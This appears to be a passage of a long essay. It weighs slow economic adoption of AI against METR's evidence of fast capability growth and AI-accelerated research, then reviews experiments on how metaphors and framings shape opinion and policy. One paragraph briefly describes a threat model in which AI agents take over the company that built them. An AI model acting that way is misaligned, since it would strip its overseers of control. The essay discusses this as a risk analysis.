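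These numbers count anyone who uses AI at all, so they are a poor measure of how much work it does. According to older figures that Narayanan cited in slides for a World Bank conference, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The share of US businesses using AI now matches the share of factory power that came from electric motors in 1909, but a business counts as a user even if it only drafts letters with AI. On a measure closer to horsepower, AI would probably be well behind where electric motors were in 1909.

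AI's effects on profits and output are still modest. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same as before. The economist Jason Furman estimated in November 2026 that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%. That increase comes from construction and equipment rather than from using AI. Furman described the signs of productivity gains as "debatable and not large".

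### Fast progress inside AI companies

METR's findings from the same month look very different. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow about tenfold in a year, to some 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

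A model with a time horizon of 27 hours can't necessarily replace an employee for 27 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its human testers are more like new hires than like staff who know a project well, that most of the tasks involve software, and that real jobs are messier. Success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

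The November update included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can easily reward a model for code that passes a test, but rewarding it for choosing a good research direction is much harder, because the choice may take months to prove right. METR did find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so the gap between these and easily scored tasks may not last.

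METR also tried to measure how much AI speeds up research. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. The main measure was an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

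METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80% of this acceleration. If so, without AI Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace, rather than 1.9 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But he notes that the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

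Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is suspicious of the timing, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and a story about accelerating progress would appeal to investors. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and it could disclose that redactions had affected its findings. The direction of the result is therefore fairly credible, but the exact figure is much less so.

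### How both sets of figures can be true

The economic surveys measure adoption, which can lag behind the advances in capability that METR measures. For example, a model can improve tenfold in the year a hospital takes to decide whether to buy the previous version.

| Stage | Electricity in US factories | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Usable motors by the 1880s | Time horizon doubling every 3.6 months |
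| Innovation | A separate motor for each machine | Up to 180% more coding activity, 30% more software releases |
| Adoption | 5% of factory power in 1899, 55% in 1919 | About a quarter of businesses, mostly for part of their work |
| Economic effect | Productivity surge in the 1920s | Productivity gains still small and disputed |

Gains also shrink from one step to the next within a single company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In July, METR (2026) estimated what the increase might mean for research, using one standard economic model in which a researcher's total output is multiplied by *M*^β, where *M* is the growth in code and β is the share of working time that coding used to take.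 If *M* is 8, total output would be about 2.8 times as high if coding had taken half of working time, and about 1.9 times as high if it had taken 30%.

This also explains how research can speed up even though reviewers reject papers that agents write alone. People at Anthropic choose the questions and judge the results, and AI does much of the work in between. One of Makrehchi's tests of whether AI still behaves like earlier technologies is whether systems materially improve their own training without human oversight. At Anthropic they do improve it, but people still supervise. Another test is whether labour markets and laws adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. Judging by the adoption figures so far, they seem to be adapting within years.

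Whether AI research will keep accelerating depends on how much each improvement helps to find the next. If a gain of 10 points leads to another of 5, then 2.5 and so on, the total never exceeds 20. If each gain leads to a larger one, progress speeds up until something else limits it. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) expects losses along the way to prevent a fast takeoff. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks METR's results rule out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute would stop AI from speeding up research, since the pace has already roughly doubled. He now expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did before, but says a shortage of compute could still become a serious obstacle later.

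### When slow adoption protects people

In a threat model about job loss, people lose work only after an employer has bought an AI system, reorganised around it and decided not to replace staff. If this takes 20 years, many people will retire or retrain first, and governments can change taxes and benefits as they learn what works. If it takes three, most of that adjustment has to happen after the jobs are gone. Slow adoption also protects against dependence on AI, because a government that has automated only a tenth of its work can still go back. Kapoor's critics would have to show that AI is removing this delay in adoption, and uptake by a quarter of businesses after four years of chatbots is weak evidence of that.

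AI laboratories can adopt their own models with hardly any delay, because the company that invents a model is also its first user and needs no outside customer or regulator to approve that use. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, observes that the organisations running thousands of agents at once are the leading AI companies, especially OpenAI and Anthropic. He considers the step from there to fears of extinction almost religious. But in Christiano's threat model, where agents take over the company that built them, no step depends on fast adoption elsewhere, so a low national average of AI use would not rule out a danger that begins at the few companies that use AI most.

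Public warnings may also come late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. For risks from automated R&D, evaluators who work inside the laboratory are more useful than surveys of businesses.

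Slow adoption can make misuse worse. A criminal who gets a model that finds software flaws can use it the same day, while hospitals need time to test and install the repairs. If 90% of 1,000 hospitals install them within a month, the criminal still has 100 targets. Resilience therefore depends on institutions acting quickly, although the theory behind it predicts they will be slow. It works best where a few organisations can protect everyone else, as when an email provider blocks a fraud or a cloud company repairs its customers' servers. Elsewhere, holding back a dangerous model for even a few months gives defenders time to catch up, so resilience will sometimes depend on the kind of restriction that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

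## Experiments on whether framings change opinion

People argue over whether to call AI a weapon or a normal technology partly because they expect the choice of words to affect policy. The words could change what the public wants, what officials pay attention to, or which institutions people think of proposing. Of these effects, psychologists have tested the one on the public most thoroughly, but their best-known experiments are about crime.

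### Crime as a beast and crime as a virus

For *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky asked 28 people how a city should deal with a real wild beast or a real virus. Everyone who imagined the beast wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it. Everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading. The psychologists then tested whether these ideas would carry over to crime.

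In one experiment, 485 students read a paragraph about rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city, but the crime figures were the same. The students then wrote down what Addison should do. Two coders, who did not know which version each student had read, sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police, and reform, such as better schools. Enforcement made up 74% of the answers in the beast group and 56% in the virus group. Only 3% of the students identified the metaphor as the most influential part of the text, and most chose the statistics.

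Changing a single word had almost the same effect in an online version (71% and 54%). The metaphor also affected what people wanted to know. When it came in the first sentence, 40% of the beast group chose to investigate the police or prisons, compared with 22% of the virus group. It made no detectable difference when it came in the last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people understand the information that follows. If so, a label for AI should matter less to someone who already knows the details. However, fewer than 200 people took part in the test with the late metaphor, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

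### A disputed replication

An experiment with only two metaphors for crime can't show whether "beast" made people favour enforcement or "virus" made them favour reform. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) therefore added a neutral version, "crime is a problem". They found no effect of the metaphor in any of their four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States.

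Reading about crime changed people's minds, whichever version they read. In two of the experiments, participants ranked five policies before and after reading. The researchers scored each person's top two choices from 0, if both were reforms, to 2, if both were enforcement. In the American one, the average rose from 0.75 to 1.15. Part of the rise may have come from a change in the question, which was about the country's ten largest cities before the text and about Addison after it. But the result suggests that hearing about a danger may matter more than the comparison used to describe it.

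Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, blamed the failed replication on one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), people rated these programmes at 59 in 2011, but a new group rated them at 37 in 2014. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted the programmes as reform, a small effect appeared in the combined data from a new experiment and the largest of the 2014 ones. Under the old coding, the virus group seemed slightly more in favour of enforcement. The new ratings are a good reason to change the coding, but the effect is fragile because its direction depends on how one policy is classified.

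They also ran a cleaner test that offered only police patrols or education reform. The effect appeared again, but at less than half its original size.

| Experiment | People | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, several phrases | 485 | 74% | 56% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, one word | 253 | 71% | 54% |
| Steen and colleagues, largest experiment, first choice | 1,026, a third with neutral wording | 53% | 55% |
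| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, combined data, new coding | 876 | 34% | 30% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, two policies | 521 | 61% | 53% |

In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky had reported that opinions differed more by metaphor than by party. In the two-policy test, however, the gap between the metaphors was about 8 percentage points, while the gap between Republicans and Democrats was 22.

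A German experiment with 115 people also produced a mixed result. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, called it a successful replication, but they left out the 26% of answers that proposed enforcement and reform equally, and they used a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. When they included those answers, as the original study had, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

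Across 91 experiments from 2000 to 2017, political metaphors shifted opinion by an average of about 0.11 standard deviations compared with literal wording. That would move a person from the 50th to about the 54th percentile of opinion. The effect was 0.04 when the metaphor changed a few words and 0.22 when the whole message was built around a comparison. Calling AI a weapon in passing therefore probably changes opinion little, and an essay that reasons from nuclear history throughout may change it somewhat more.

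Experiments may still underestimate the effect of metaphors in real politics, where the language may be harsher. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, found that the metaphors scholars analyse in political texts are typically more negative and extreme than those used in experiments. However, scholars may choose the most striking examples to write about.

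### Do stories of extinction distract from present harms?

Chiang's charge that people fear the wrong thing implies that stories about rogue AI leave them less worried about what companies are already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, either about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the items in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed more in content than in tone.

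The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first study, people who read them also rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harms. In every group of the third study, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

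One result did suggest that extinction headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second study, the headlines lowered ratings of how serious those harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. The larger third study found no such drop. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if no real effects existed, that many tests would produce three or four false positives at the usual 5% threshold.

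A short survey can't settle whether talk of long-term AI risk distracts a whole society from present problems. Participants answered just after reading a few headlines, whereas public debate repeats the same themes for years. They could also rate both dangers highly, but newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention unresolved. Hoes likewise told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

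A different problem for people who campaign on AI risk may be that extinction does not hold the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. They think concern rises more when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. Hoes and Gilardi's results fit this, since their participants worried most about immediate harms without prompting.

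### The metaphors people choose for themselves

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, collected people's own comparisons. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked roughly 12,000 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ...". They used software to group similar answers, then merged the groups by hand into 20 common metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a thief and a god. They also used language models to estimate how human-like, warm and competent AI sounded in each answer. Over the period, the estimates rose by 34% for human-likeness and 41% for warmth.

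The type of metaphor and these three qualities together accounted for about 21% of the variation in people's trust in AI and 18% of the variation in their willingness to use it. People who called AI a thief trusted it less, but this doesn't show that the metaphor caused the distrust. An illustrator who thinks AI companies took her work, for example, probably distrusted AI before anyone asked her for a metaphor.

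Politicians and the public seem to use different metaphors for AI. Diffusion's *UK Compass*, a consultancy report based on a December 2025 survey of 2,911 British adults, found that people described AI as a brain, a machine, a monster or a fake, while politicians preferred journeys, races and war. The journey, the politicians' favourite, made up only 2.3% of the public's descriptions. Diffusion concludes that persuasion that starts with politicians' metaphors never reaches the public, but people can understand and accept a metaphor they wouldn't have come up with themselves.

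The survey also included an argument similar to the comparison with capitalism, which was that AI should be regulated to rein in billionaires. A majority of people who vote for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, preferred it to a pro-business alternative. They may already have agreed with it, so their preference doesn't show that the argument changed their opinion.

In *Narrative Frames*, Daniel Stone (2026) proposes a standard way to classify such language. Stone sorted 685 metaphors from an existing database and checked the groups against 82 earlier studies, which produced 49 types. Researchers could use these types to count how often politicians describe AI as a race, for example, and to identify metaphors they never use. The method doesn't measure whether any metaphor changes opinion. Stone describes metaphors as highly persuasive, which is a stronger claim than the experiments on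 political metaphors support.

### A missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have told some people that AI is like nuclear weapons and others that it is like the internet, a corporation or a new species. The closest recent work varies the policy instead of the comparison. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people in seven countries evaluated regulations whose features were varied at random. On average, they preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. Many people therefore already favour the kind of control that the nuclear comparison is used to support, so that comparison has less scope to change their opinions.

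The missing experiment would not be hard to run. It would test the four comparisons against a neutral version, and a separate group would rate the policies beforehand to avoid a dispute like the one over neighbourhood watch. Researchers would need about 660 people per group, or 3,300 across the five versions, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in the two-policy crime test.

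Comparisons for AI might have weaker effects than the crime metaphors did. People agreed on what to do about a beast, but experts who compare AI with nuclear weapons disagree about which policies the comparison supports, as Amodei and Thompson did over chip sales to China.

### Getting a legislator's attention

Officials may react to framings differently from survey participants, because they know more about policy and have parties, donors and voters to consider. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports an experiment in which researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error or growing competition with China. Others offered expert information or only described the think tank. The researchers recorded who clicked on the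 material or signed up for a webinar.

Stories raised engagement by 30% compared with the basic description, and did about as well as expert information, according to a summary in The Living Library. LSE's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that stories about ethical harm engaged legislators in both parties as much as stories about economic competition did. This is fairly good evidence that stories help to get officials' attention. But a click doesn't show how a legislator will vote, and a story about a wrongful arrest gives an example of harm from AI rather than comparing AI with something else.

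Officials may also pick up ideas from public debate. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, studied how Americans and federal policymakers discussed AI's economic, geopolitical and ethical sides. Policymakers tended to pay more attention to AI after the public did, but only when the public had been discussing the economy. This order is weak evidence of influence, because officials could be reacting to the same news more slowly than the public.

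*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American politicians invoke an arms race with China to argue against regulating AI. Senator Ted Cruz, for instance, said that the way to win was to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style rules. The paper argues that this language limits what legislators are willing to consider. Its examples show that the argument is common, but they don't show that it changes legislators' views, because a senator who already opposed regulation would also have good reason to talk about a race.

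### Where proposals for institutions come from

No experiment has shown that a comparison leads people to propose a particular institution. The evidence comes from case histories like Maas's, in which people may have chosen comparisons that suited their plans. Thibodeau and Boroditsky mention two examples from crime policy. Ronald Reagan declared a war on drugs in the 1980s, and harsher sentences followed, but politicians who wanted harsher sentences would also have liked the language of war. In Chicago, an epidemiologist set up a programme that treats violence like an infectious disease and tries to stop it spreading between people. The comparison clearly shaped the details of the programme, but he already knew how to control epidemics, so his training may explain both.

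Details like these are the most useful historical evidence because they can show what someone borrowed. OpenAI's leaders took the idea of inspections from the IAEA, while Afina and Lewis, who rejected the nuclear comparison, borrowed from the approval of medicines. Comparisons therefore probably influence which institutions people propose, though some people will have chosen an institution first and then found a comparison to support it.

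Historians could tell these explanations apart by examining early drafts and private letters. If a proposal already had its main features before anyone mentioned nuclear weapons, the comparison probably helped win support for it rather than shape its design. The same check would be useful for Maas's cases.
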